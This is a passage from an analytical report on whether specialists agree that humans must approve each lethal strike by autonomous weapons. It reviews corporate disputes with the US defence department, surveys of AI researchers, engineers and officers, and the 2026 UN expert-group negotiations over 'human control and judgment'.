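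Anthropic's chief executive based the company's refusal on the current limits of AI systems and their oversight, not on a principled objection to machines killing. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that current frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the oversight and guardrails such weapons would need did not exist. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable.

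Amodei wrote about surveillance differently, calling it incompatible with democratic values. TechCentral.ie quotes another statement in which he gives unreliable models as the reason for the weapons exception and fundamental rights as the reason for the surveillance exception. Anthropic therefore objected to building fully autonomous weapons with present models, and better models and safeguards could remove that objection. The weapons exception was also narrower than the approval claim. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which seems to exclude a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.

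Fox News quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Anthropic had already said in early March that it did not want any part in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". The two sides were arguing over who may limit the use of a product, and neither proposed requiring a person to approve every strike.

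OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. The contract clause is weaker, because it bars the department from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, the clause by itself could permit some weapons that attack without human approval.

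Besides relying on the clause, OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety software in place and has security-cleared staff "in the loop", by which it means engineers and researchers who oversee the deployment, not operators who approve strikes. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This argument is persuasive for a drone with no radio link, but less so for a weapon with a dependable connection, which could in principle receive its targets from a distant server.

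The company also says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, based on the published language and Supreme Court precedent. If they are right, the clause would become less strict if the Pentagon relaxed its policy.

Anthropic's dispute went to court after the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. On 27 August 2026 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on one of the designations, calling the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found that designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to the law firm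 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first statute concerns risks from an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit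 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the litigation, as did the Google and OpenAI employees. The signatories of such briefs wanted Anthropic to win, but some may have wanted this because of free speech or procurement law, without having a settled view on who must approve a strike.

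### What signatures can show

A signature is good evidence that the signatory was willing to back the text in public. When Hinton, Bengio and Russell sign a warning about autonomous weapons, nobody can fairly dismiss the worry as a fringe opinion among AI researchers. A pledge is stronger evidence of conviction than a petition because it commits the signatory to turn down work. A company that risks a government contract over its position shows even more conviction. However, signatures, pledges and company positions do not measure how common the view is.

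Signatures on an open letter are not enough to establish what share of a field agrees, because they don't show how big the field is or what the people who didn't sign think. The 3,037 researchers who signed the 2015 letter would be about 30 per cent of a field of 10,000 people, but only 3 per cent of a field of 100,000. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, or supported a ban but disliked the word "offensive". Some may have worried about their employer, and many probably never saw the letter.

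Those who claim a consensus can reasonably reply that the signatories include some of the most respected people in AI, and that organised letters on the other side seem scarce. If half the field disagreed, one might expect to have heard from them.

The lack of a counter-letter is probably weak evidence of agreement, because one would be unlikely even if many specialists disagreed. No treaty banned these weapons, so opponents of a ban already had the outcome they wanted and little reason to petition for it. A letter defending "killer robots" would also attract hostile headlines, and serving officers and engineers at arms companies may need permission to sign anything political. Undecided people rarely organise. Disagreement is more likely to come from individuals, such as the dissenting roboticist Semafor mentioned.

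The signatories are more expert on some questions than others. Hinton's opinion carries a lot of weight on how neural networks fail, but he has no special authority on what proportionality requires of a commander, and few of the people who know most about that would have been at an AI conference in 2015. The scarcity of counter-letters is modest evidence that few AI researchers were eager to defend these weapons in public. It is much weaker evidence about military lawyers and officers, because the organisers of these letters were mostly not addressing them.

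## Surveys of AI researchers, military officers and other specialists

Surveys should be better evidence than open letters of whether experts agree, because they also include people who disagree or have no opinion. Several teams have surveyed specialists about military AI since 2019, but they mostly asked about research, jobs, comfort and trust, and rarely came close to asking who must approve a strike.

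### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

The most detailed evidence about AI researchers comes from a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Some had a paper accepted in 2018, while others had one accepted in 2015 and had already taken part in a 2016 survey. The team promised a $250 gift card to one respondent in ten, and 524 people (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

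Each respondent saw two randomly chosen questions out of three about military work, which covered lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and algorithms for military storage and transport. The weapons question asked 306 people whether they supported or opposed researchers in the country where they worked "working on the development of lethal autonomous weapons" for that country's military. A note explained that such weapons can choose targets and fire without further help "once activated by a human".

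Of the 306 respondents, 178 (58 per cent) strongly opposed the research and 48 (16 per cent) somewhat opposed it. Another 44 (14 per cent) neither supported nor opposed it, 20 (7 per cent) somewhat supported it and 2 (1 per cent) strongly supported it. Eleven said they didn't know, and 3 gave no answer. On the question Zhang and colleagues asked, about three quarters of respondents were therefore opposed, outnumbering supporters by about ten to one, though more than a fifth were neutral or in favour.

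Most of these people did not object to all military work. Only 6 per cent strongly opposed research on logistics, and 44 per cent supported it. Surveillance fell in between, with 41 per cent opposed and 28 per cent in favour.

The opponents of weapons research also said they would act on their view. If their own organisation took up such work, 75 per cent of them would avoid the project, 69 per cent would raise their concern with a superior and 61 per cent would sign a petition. Some 42 per cent would resign or threaten to, which is 31 per cent of everyone who saw the question. These are predictions about a hypothetical employer, and people may be less willing to act when their income is at risk. Still, the answers suggest that respondents were not just giving the socially acceptable response.

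### What the researchers were and were not asked

Three quarters of AI researchers opposed researchers developing the weapons, which doesn't show that they think a human must approve each strike. They may have other reasons, such as expecting an arms race, doubting that the software will work, or distrusting the armed forces that would receive it. A researcher who wants no AI in any weapon would have answered "strongly oppose", but so might one who would accept the weapons if an officer confirmed every target. Someone could also support the research, perhaps to deter a rival, and still want a person to approve every strike in a war.

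The definition makes the result somewhat more informative. Respondents read that a human activates the weapon, and most still opposed the research, so activation alone did not make it acceptable to them. But Zhang and colleagues did not offer a version in which a person also approves each target, so we can't tell whether approval would have changed any answers. The comparison with logistics doesn't show this either. Storage software neither kills anyone nor chooses whom to kill, so respondents may have been reacting to the killing, the choosing or both.

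Their answers about Project Maven suggest that they were worried about more than human approval. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Maven, a Pentagon project to develop software that detects and classifies objects. Among the respondents, 59 per cent supported the decision and 9 per cent opposed it. Those more strongly against weapons research also tended to support the withdrawal more strongly. Maven's software was not a weapon that fires by itself, so many of these researchers evidently had doubts about helping the military even with much less autonomous technology.

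Distrust of the armed forces probably explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues asked how far respondents trusted various institutions to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Respondents gave the military of the country where they worked an average of 0.83. Those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, about half what the American public gave it. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because the logistics software would have gone to the same armed forces.

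Another question in the survey asked how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage a list of issues over the next ten years, including developing treaties "to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons". The 157 people who saw this issue gave it an average of 2.47 out of 3, between "somewhat important" and "very important". This shows support for some kind of international control, but the word "misuse" implies that a proper use may exist. A respondent who wanted a total ban and one who wanted only to keep the weapons away from terrorists could both have answered "very important".

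### How far the 2019 result reaches

Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and their published work was less influential on average. This may not have affected the weapons result much, since the academics and industry researchers who responded gave nearly identical answers, averaging −1.31 and −1.29 respectively on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The views of the majority who did not respond are unknown.

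Opinions differed more by where respondents took their first degree. The average was −1.46 for those who took it in Europe, −1.24 for the United States and −0.89 for China. The Chinese group had only 41 people, so its average is imprecise, but it was still close to "somewhat oppose". Very few respondents were doing research in China, so the survey provides little evidence about researchers in Chinese laboratories, who are very important to any claim about experts worldwide.

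The answers also date from 2019, more than two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before anyone was arguing in court about whether a language model could direct weapons. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that they had captured views at one moment while norms were still changing. The war may since have persuaded some researchers that democracies need these weapons, and experience with unreliable models may have turned others against them. The later surveys described below covered different groups and used different questions, so they can't show which effect was stronger.

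### Technology workers and the Pentagon

A few months after that survey, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asked people in the US AI industry about working for the Department of Defense. For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses, a rate of 4 per cent.

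When asked how they felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38 per cent of respondents were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and less than a quarter negative. These answers look far more permissive than the 2019 result, but much of the gap could come from the different questions, since "an AI project" could mean software that predicts when a truck needs new brakes.

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each person read about one of several hypothetical contracts. Among those who read about predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing to work on the contract, compared with 42 per cent of those who read about American combat efforts. The second figure needs careful handling as evidence about autonomous weapons. The combat contract was for software to "enhance soldier effectiveness in the battlefield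 through the use of augmented reality headsets", and a soldier wearing a headset still decides whether to shoot. The sample was also small, with eight of the 19 people who read that version willing to work on it.

When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason not to work on a Pentagon project, 59 per cent mentioned causing harm in their written answers. Some named autonomous weapons, while others objected only if the project had a combat or offensive use. In a separate question, just over 40 per cent said that a defensive application would make them more willing to take part. Zhang and colleagues described their findings as consistent with CSET's. Both groups were indeed warier of work closer to combat, but the CSET survey did not measure opposition to weapons that choose their own targets.

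The research organisation RAND came closer to doing so. Its report *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* surveyed software engineers and other technical staff. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov (2022), 1,178 people took part between December 2020 and April 2021. They came from large Silicon Valley companies, defence contractors and the alumni of leading computer science universities. RAND described scenarios in which the US military might use AI and asked respondents how comfortable they were with each.

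CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys and reports that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. It also calls them "uniformly uncomfortable" with this, which is too strong if the other 29 per cent did not say they were uncomfortable. Pacifism can explain hardly any of this discomfort, because nearly 90 per cent of respondents, according to ExecutiveGov, thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies.

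Of the surveys of specialists discussed here, this one comes closest to testing the approval claim, but "unsupervised" does not mean "unapproved". An operator on the loop supervises a weapon without approving its strikes. The 71 per cent could include both engineers who would accept this arrangement and engineers who would insist that a human approve each target. The figure is therefore better evidence for the control claim, though still indirect, because someone can be uncomfortable with a weapon and still think that their country needs it.

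Respondents to the RAND survey also showed significant concern about AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a human, so human approval did not remove the problem for some engineers. Yet respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of protective uses that included intercepting uncrewed weapon systems by force. For engineers who had both reactions, whether the target is a person or a drone seems to matter at least as much as who gives the final order.

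Both surveys had very low response rates. RAND heard from 1.1 per cent of the people it approached. The figures for CSET's own survey conflict. CSET's comparison gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 per cent, which would mean nearly 12,000 invitations, but the 2020 report gives 160 responses from about 4,000 people. Aiken and colleagues found that their respondents resembled the wider AI workforce in location and employer size, but warned that respondents and non-respondents might have had different attitudes to the Pentagon. They called their results a first step and not definitive.

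### Officers and national security practitioners

Military officers know much more than software engineers about how commanders use weapons, and they would have to follow any rule on approval. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending that college and the Naval War College. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, which shows respondents descriptions whose features vary at random. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, each officer rated nine scenarios. One might describe a non-lethal system under some human control, and another a lethal system under none. Researchers can estimate how much a feature raises or lowers trust by comparing the average ratings of systems with and without it.

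Lushenko found that officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. The officers cared about protecting civilians and soldiers as well as completing the mission. These findings count against the idea that military personnel simply defer to machines, an idea Lushenko attributes to earlier research. According to Brookings' account, the officers also questioned the merits of teaming humans with machines.

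These results fit the control claim, but they don't establish that officers hold it. If human control raises the average rating, officers prefer systems that have it, but they may still be willing to use one that lacks it. An officer could also trust a weapon to hit the right target and still believe, on legal or moral grounds, that a person must approve the strike. Lushenko defined trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, so his measure could not detect that belief.

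He deliberately chose trust over "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" because, in his view, people often use those two terms interchangeably and it is unclear how to measure either. He also uses "on the loop" unusually, to describe a human who supervises an algorithm's recommendations. A person whose decision the weapon has to wait for would normally count as in the loop. It would therefore be risky to read his results as showing which of these arrangements officers prefer.

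Lushenko's article is also about the strategic decisions leaders face when they consider using force abroad. He argues that the officers' attitudes probably carry over to the battlefield, because these officers connect tactical operations to strategy. That is plausible, but he also cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. An officer who wants human control over AI advice to a president may feel differently about a gun that must stop a missile within ten seconds. Lushenko mentions that Miron and colleagues found in 2025 that senior British officers weighed a largely similar set of factors, which at least suggests that the results are not unique to Americans.

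A more recent survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covers a broader group of more than 100 defence and security practitioners. It was conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the best-known open letters against autonomous weapons. Most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. They would not prioritise developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they leaned towards caution over speed.

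Not all security professionals are eager to automate. But this caution is about losing control of very advanced AI, which is a different problem from who approves a drone's target. A simple loitering munition with a fixed list of radar signatures poses no risk of an AI catastrophe, even if no human approves its strikes.

### Do the professions differ?

The table lists the questions most relevant to human control and the two CSET questions that people could mistake for evidence about it.

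| Population and date | Sample and response rate | Question | Result | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 306 saw this question; 17% of 3,030 took part in the survey | Support or oppose researchers in their country "working on the development of lethal autonomous weapons" for its military | 74% opposed, including 58% strongly; 7% supported | None directly |
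| The same researchers | 157 saw this question | Importance of treaties "to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons" | Average 2.47 on a scale from 0 to 3 | None directly; closest to the control claim |
| US AI professionals, 2020 (Aiken and colleagues) | 140 answered this question; 4% of about 4,000 took part | Whether they "generally feel negative, neutral, or positive" about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under 25% negative | None |
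| The same professionals | 19 saw this version | Willingness to work on augmented reality headsets for soldiers in combat | 42% willing | None |
| US software engineers, 2020–21 (RAND, as reported by CSET) | 1,178; 1.1% | Comfort with military uses of AI, including unsupervised lethal force | 71% uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force | Control claim, indirectly; approval and supervision not separated |
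| US officers, 2023 (Lushenko) | Officers at two war colleges, nine scenarios each | Trust in AI systems whose features varied at random | Human control, precision and non-lethal use raised trust | None directly; closest to the control claim |

The surveys don't support ranking the professions by strictness, although in the results column machine-learning researchers seem the strictest, AI professionals in industry fairly relaxed, and officers somewhere in between. Each group answered a different question. The researchers judged a weapon that fires on its own, the professionals judged Pentagon funding in general, and the officers compared systems with one another. If Aiken and colleagues had asked their 160 respondents the 2019 weapons question, the answers might have looked much like those of the researchers.

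The closest figures in the table are the 74 per cent of researchers who opposed developing autonomous weapons and the 71 per cent of engineers who were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force. The similarity means little because these are different attitudes, and a small change in either definition could have widened the gap.

Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable because everyone answered the same kind of question. RAND put its scenarios to people in Silicon Valley and at defence contractors. *AI for Military Uses*, an i-HLS trade article on the results, relays RAND's conclusion that the civilian and military worlds are less divided over AI than one might think. ExecutiveGov reports that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, a much smaller share than the 71 per cent of all respondents who objected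 to unsupervised lethal force. The groups and questions differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that many engineers who can accept AI in lethal operations are uneasy about using it without human supervision.

All these groups were more accepting of technology the further its use was from killing. Researchers tolerated logistics software, AI professionals preferred disaster relief, engineers approved of protective uses, and officers placed more trust in non-lethal systems. This pattern held across very different question wordings, so it is unlikely to come from how one question was phrased. The effect of human control is less well established because only the RAND and Lushenko surveys varied that control, but the effect was in the same direction in both.

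Experience with the military may explain some of the remaining variation. In the CSET survey, people who had worked for an employer with Pentagon research contracts were more positive about Pentagon-funded research, especially if they had worked on the funded projects themselves. Familiarity may reduce suspicion, or people who dislike the military may avoid those employers. Either way, an engineer at a defence contractor and a university researcher who disagree about an autonomous weapon may agree on what human control requires but differ over whether they trust the people who would use the weapon.

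### The missing question

None of the surveys in the table asked specialists whether a human must approve each lethal strike, and none asked who should be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Pollsters have asked the public about approval, and 79 per cent of 1,976 US adults said that a human should always make the final decision before lethal force, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). For AI researchers, the surveys show only that most of those who answered in 2019 did not want colleagues to build weapons that fire on their own.

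No survey found so far has tested the approval claim on a representative sample across the relevant professions. The search covered surveys of machine-learning researchers, US technology workers, US officers and national security practitioners. It did not include the surveys of Australian officer cadets by Jai Galliott and colleagues, polls of lawyers or international relations scholars, or 2025 and 2026 surveys of AI researchers, so a more direct test may exist.

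The absence of lawyers is a particular problem, because much of the dispute is about what the law of armed conflict requires before an attack. In a short version of their study published in 2022, Zhang and colleagues suggested that future surveys include AI ethicists and social scientists. Military lawyers would be at least as useful, as would officers who have had to decide in war whether to let a weapon fire without their approval.

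## What state delegations have agreed at the United Nations talks

The mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) calls for legal, military and technological expertise, so its meetings in Geneva include some of the specialists the surveys did not cover. But a military lawyer who privately believes a person should approve every strike will still read out a statement against that idea if her government opposes it. The Group's agreements therefore show what governments will accept, and only indirectly what their advisers think.

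The agreed text needs careful reading even as evidence of what governments think, because consensus among the CCW's 128 states parties means only that none of them blocked it. A state that wanted far more and a state that wanted nothing can both let the same paragraph pass. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026, told delegates that their report could list only what they could agree on together, not what everyone wanted (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 3 September). The UN produces these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so quotations from them may contain small errors. The software usually writes LAWS, the diplomats' abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems, as "laws".

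### From the guiding principles to the December 2025 draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that CCW parties first agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts on these weapons. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The GGE's report that year also concluded that armed forces must apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions through a human chain of command. Neither passage specifies when a person has to decide, so a navy could accept both and still let a captain set a gun to fire by itself.

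In 2023 the parties gave the Group the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let states write down what a treaty might contain without accepting that there would ever be one. In den Bosch drew up a "rolling text" in 2024, and delegations revised it at successive meetings until September 2026.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a working combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The text opens with a warning that there is no consensus on any part until there is consensus on the whole. For the human role, it uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the control required depends on the circumstances.

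In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 42 states noted a "growing convergence" around this phrase and called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation had already argued in May 2025 that the phrase was new, that international humanitarian law (IHL) did not require it, and that states interpreted it differently. The delegation also opposed joining judgement and control "in a single package", arguing that a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations.

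At the March 2026 session the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care", dropping the word "control". The change matters because an officer can act carefully and in good faith when launching a weapon that nobody can steer or recall afterwards.

### Why delegations argued about word order

In den Bosch circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026. Paragraph 36 required "human judgment and control" and added that this did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. The Group's last session opened on 31 August, and the next day he showed a revised version on screen that read "human control and judgment".

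In the United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon, delegates read parts of the new paragraph aloud. According to its first sentence, "control and human judgment" with regard to these weapons "are needed" to uphold compliance with international law. According to its second, "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly", "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use will comply with IHL. This wording comes from the chair's proposal of 1 September. In the report that states adopted three days later, the paragraph has a different number and may differ in its details.

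Pakistan's delegate objected to changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", because "human" would no longer apply to both nouns. The delegate warned that the new order invited the reading that "a machine could control itself". In the delegate's view, people take every control measure, since they draw the boundary of the search area, limit the time and choose the target types. Human Rights Watch (2026) had also strongly recommended that "human" apply to both nouns.

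The United Kingdom supported the new order. Its delegate explained that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a state might need to comply with IHL, and that the critical thing was to keep human judgement about what the law requires. If a loitering munition switches itself off when it leaves a set area, the British view treats this as a control on the weapon that carries out an earlier human judgement. Pakistan would answer that the control is human because a human drew the boundary. The two delegations may have disagreed less about how such a munition should work than about how a lawyer could later interpret the sentence.

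Israel, Japan and Australia also welcomed the change. Israel's delegate said that presenting "human judgment and control" as one concept led some readers to infer ongoing human control over the weapon. He wanted room for people to exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

Norway, Belgium, Sri Lanka and China preferred the old order. Norway said "human judgment and control" was already a major concession, and Belgium recalled that it was a compromise for the many delegations that had first asked for "meaningful human control". Greece, Canada and Bulgaria were among those that preferred the old order but would accept the new one, though Canada and Bulgaria would do so only if the second sentence stayed. On the same day, two civil society groups held a side event whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'",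 according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026).

### Is one decision before launch enough?

The clause beginning "provided they determine" probably matters more to the approval claim than the word order, which attracted the most attention. The clause raises the question of whether someone has to judge each use of a weapon, and when.

Israel and Norway had opposite concerns about this clause. Israel thought it might require a human determination "in each specific use". In its view, IHL does not require this, and such a requirement would contradict the idea of indirect control. It proposed deleting the determination and requiring only that the use comply with the law. Norway feared the clause would mean that a single determination before activation was always enough. Its delegate said that one would sometimes be enough, but that the duty of constant care in Article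 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

Pakistan made a similar objection, based on the sentence's grammar. The sentence made control conditional on a determination, so a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is "an ability to act". The same distinction is an objection to the American wording of March. A commander who studies a town for a week before launching a swarm over it has taken care, but if the town fills with refugees an hour after the launch, he may have no capacity to respond.

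Ireland had proposed a compromise that morning. Under its text, constant direct human control was not necessary, but people had to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Panama, Pakistan, Colombia and Denmark spoke well of the proposal, and Norway offered an amended version that mentioned reassessment.

Singapore objected to the last phrase. Its delegate gave the hypothetical example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the time or mental capacity to intervene meaningfully. The delegate thought that a duty to give effect to judgement throughout the operation seemed to imply constant control, which would contradict autonomy and be impossible in practice. Finland's delegate added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. She also thought that an autonomous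 weapon's own software could call off an attack at any point in the authorised operation, even when a person no longer could.

Norway replied that Singapore had misread the proposal. It said that whenever the law requires a new judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon, but they need not steer it all the time. This is workable for a munition that circles for hours, because people will have time to reassess. In Singapore's example, it seems to leave people with no duty to intervene during the few seconds of the engagement, so the two delegations may have wanted the same outcome there.

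The United States said it appreciated Ireland's worry that a long time might pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects. It suggested adding measures, where feasible, to call off, pause or redirect an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. The US delegate regarded three measures as always necessary under the rules on attacks: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its expected effects, and limiting harm to civilians. The delegate did not include the ability to intervene because it is sometimes not feasible. How much this differs in practice from Norway's position depends on who decides what is feasible, since a state can make intervention infeasible by choosing to buy a munition without a radio link.

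### What the Red Cross told the delegations

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states for years to adopt binding limits on autonomous weapons. But its delegate agreed with several states, including Ireland, Switzerland and France, that international humanitarian law does "not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system itself". In the ICRC's view, the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It described this as a consequence of existing rules, not a new standard.

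The ICRC accepted that a person need not control the weapon directly, but it required control over the weapon's effects in the particular attack, so a general assurance that the weapon usually performs well would not be enough. It also shared New Zealand's concern that compliance had to include acting on a determination, not just making one.

It then defended the practical measures in paragraph 38 as a minimum. These covered four things:

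- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations;
- limits on the types of targets and on the scale, duration and area of the operation;
- a rule that only a human may make or authorise a substantial change to the mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time.

None of the measures set a maximum area or a maximum time. The ICRC argued that they were already so general that presenting them as optional would make them meaningless. It wanted to restore language from earlier versions limiting targets to those that are military objectives by nature and referring to the number of engagements.

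A limit on the number of engagements directly affects how often a human must approve attacks. Norway's delegate explained that a weapon might attack only a certain number of times before it needed some kind of new authorisation. A limit of one would require a human decision for every strike, while a limit of fifty would let one decision cover fifty strikes. Nobody who spoke that afternoon proposed a limit of one. Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and Nigeria also wanted the reference to the number of engagements restored, while Denmark welcomed its deletion.

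Israel, Canada and Australia regarded the list as examples from which a state could choose what the situation required. Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and that control and human judgement were a means of complying with IHL, not a separate legal duty. Norway's delegate praised the sentence introducing the list as "quite clever" because it did not say whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Both sides' acceptance of that sentence is therefore weak evidence that they agreed on the question.

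China's preferred wording would put it among the stricter states, but its comments on the measures place it closer to the permissive ones. Its delegate called human control a core element and wanted to return to the phrase "human judgment and control". The delegate also objected that the references to scale, duration and area were too limiting, and worried that the rule on changing mission parameters might lead to constant human control.

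### The delegations that wanted more

Panama's delegate rejected the complaint that human control was vague, describing the concept as the product of more than ten years of discussion. Panama thought it necessary for determining who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Bangladesh accepted indirect control, but did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", and asked that a human make a determination based on the circumstances of the attack, beyond a general legal assessment. Nigeria likewise warned against "nominal or ineffective" involvement.

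Sri Lanka went furthest, with its delegate calling the word "indirectly" a legal loophole that would let machines carry out attacks without active human supervision in real time. The delegate also argued that machines cannot do the reasoning needed to assess proportionality or recognise a surrender. Taken literally, this position would rule out weapons that rely only on limits set before launch. It would not require a human to approve every strike, however, because real-time supervision only puts a human on the loop. In the same statement, Sri Lanka acknowledged the practical side of direct and indirect control and welcomed proposals to bridge the gap.

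Belgium raised a narrower concern about the rule on changing mission parameters. A weapon might propose a new mission and an employee of its manufacturer might approve it, in which case a human would formally have authorised the change. Belgium therefore asked that the person giving approval be someone operating the system. A rule requiring approval of strikes would have the same weakness unless it specified who may approve them and what that person must know.

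Delegations disagreed much less about responsibility. In the United Nations (2026) transcript for the afternoon of 2 September, Peru insisted that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and Mozambique made the same point about responsibility. Ukraine and the United Kingdom supported the paragraphs on accountability but wanted changes to the wording. Ukraine wanted the text to say that states must ensure accountability for "the use of" means and methods of warfare. Delegations argued over what states must do at home to investigate violations, but in these exchanges no delegation suggested that a machine could be held responsible for an attack, or that nobody should be.

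### How the Group reached consensus

In den Bosch moved the question of human involvement to a private meeting of states parties on the evening of 2 September, so the public record is missing an important part of that argument. The next morning he presented a revised draft that renumbered paragraph 36 as 35 and removed paragraph 34, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing, among other things. He explained that some states could not accept the word "shall" in the removed paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

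Several delegations, including Brazil and Canada, now spoke of a "landing zone". Switzerland and Austria called the text a minimum. France said the text was not a treaty, and Portugal's delegate said that delegations had more room for flexibility because they were not codifying or developing international law. This helps explain how so many governments could accept the same words, since a government that would fight over a binding sentence may accept a non-binding one, particularly late in the final week.

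On 4 September, In den Bosch read into the record the Group's understanding of its description of the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the description applies to systems based on what they can do, not their purpose or main function. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system then finds the individual objects, the system still counts as autonomous. The US directive on autonomous weapons makes nearly the same distinction.

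Before the decision, which did not need a vote, Türkiye said for the record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. In its view, those references also did not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye added that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

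The chair then proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official adoption date is Friday 4 September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday and notes that the text was not yet public.

A few days later In den Bosch presented the outcome to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. He said the report contained a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United Nations transcript garbles the start of this as "controlling human judgment", but Türkiye's statement on 4 September confirms the word order. The phrase about international law closely resembles a proposal the United States had made earlier in the week. On both points, the adopted text seems to have moved towards the states that wanted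 weaker requirements.

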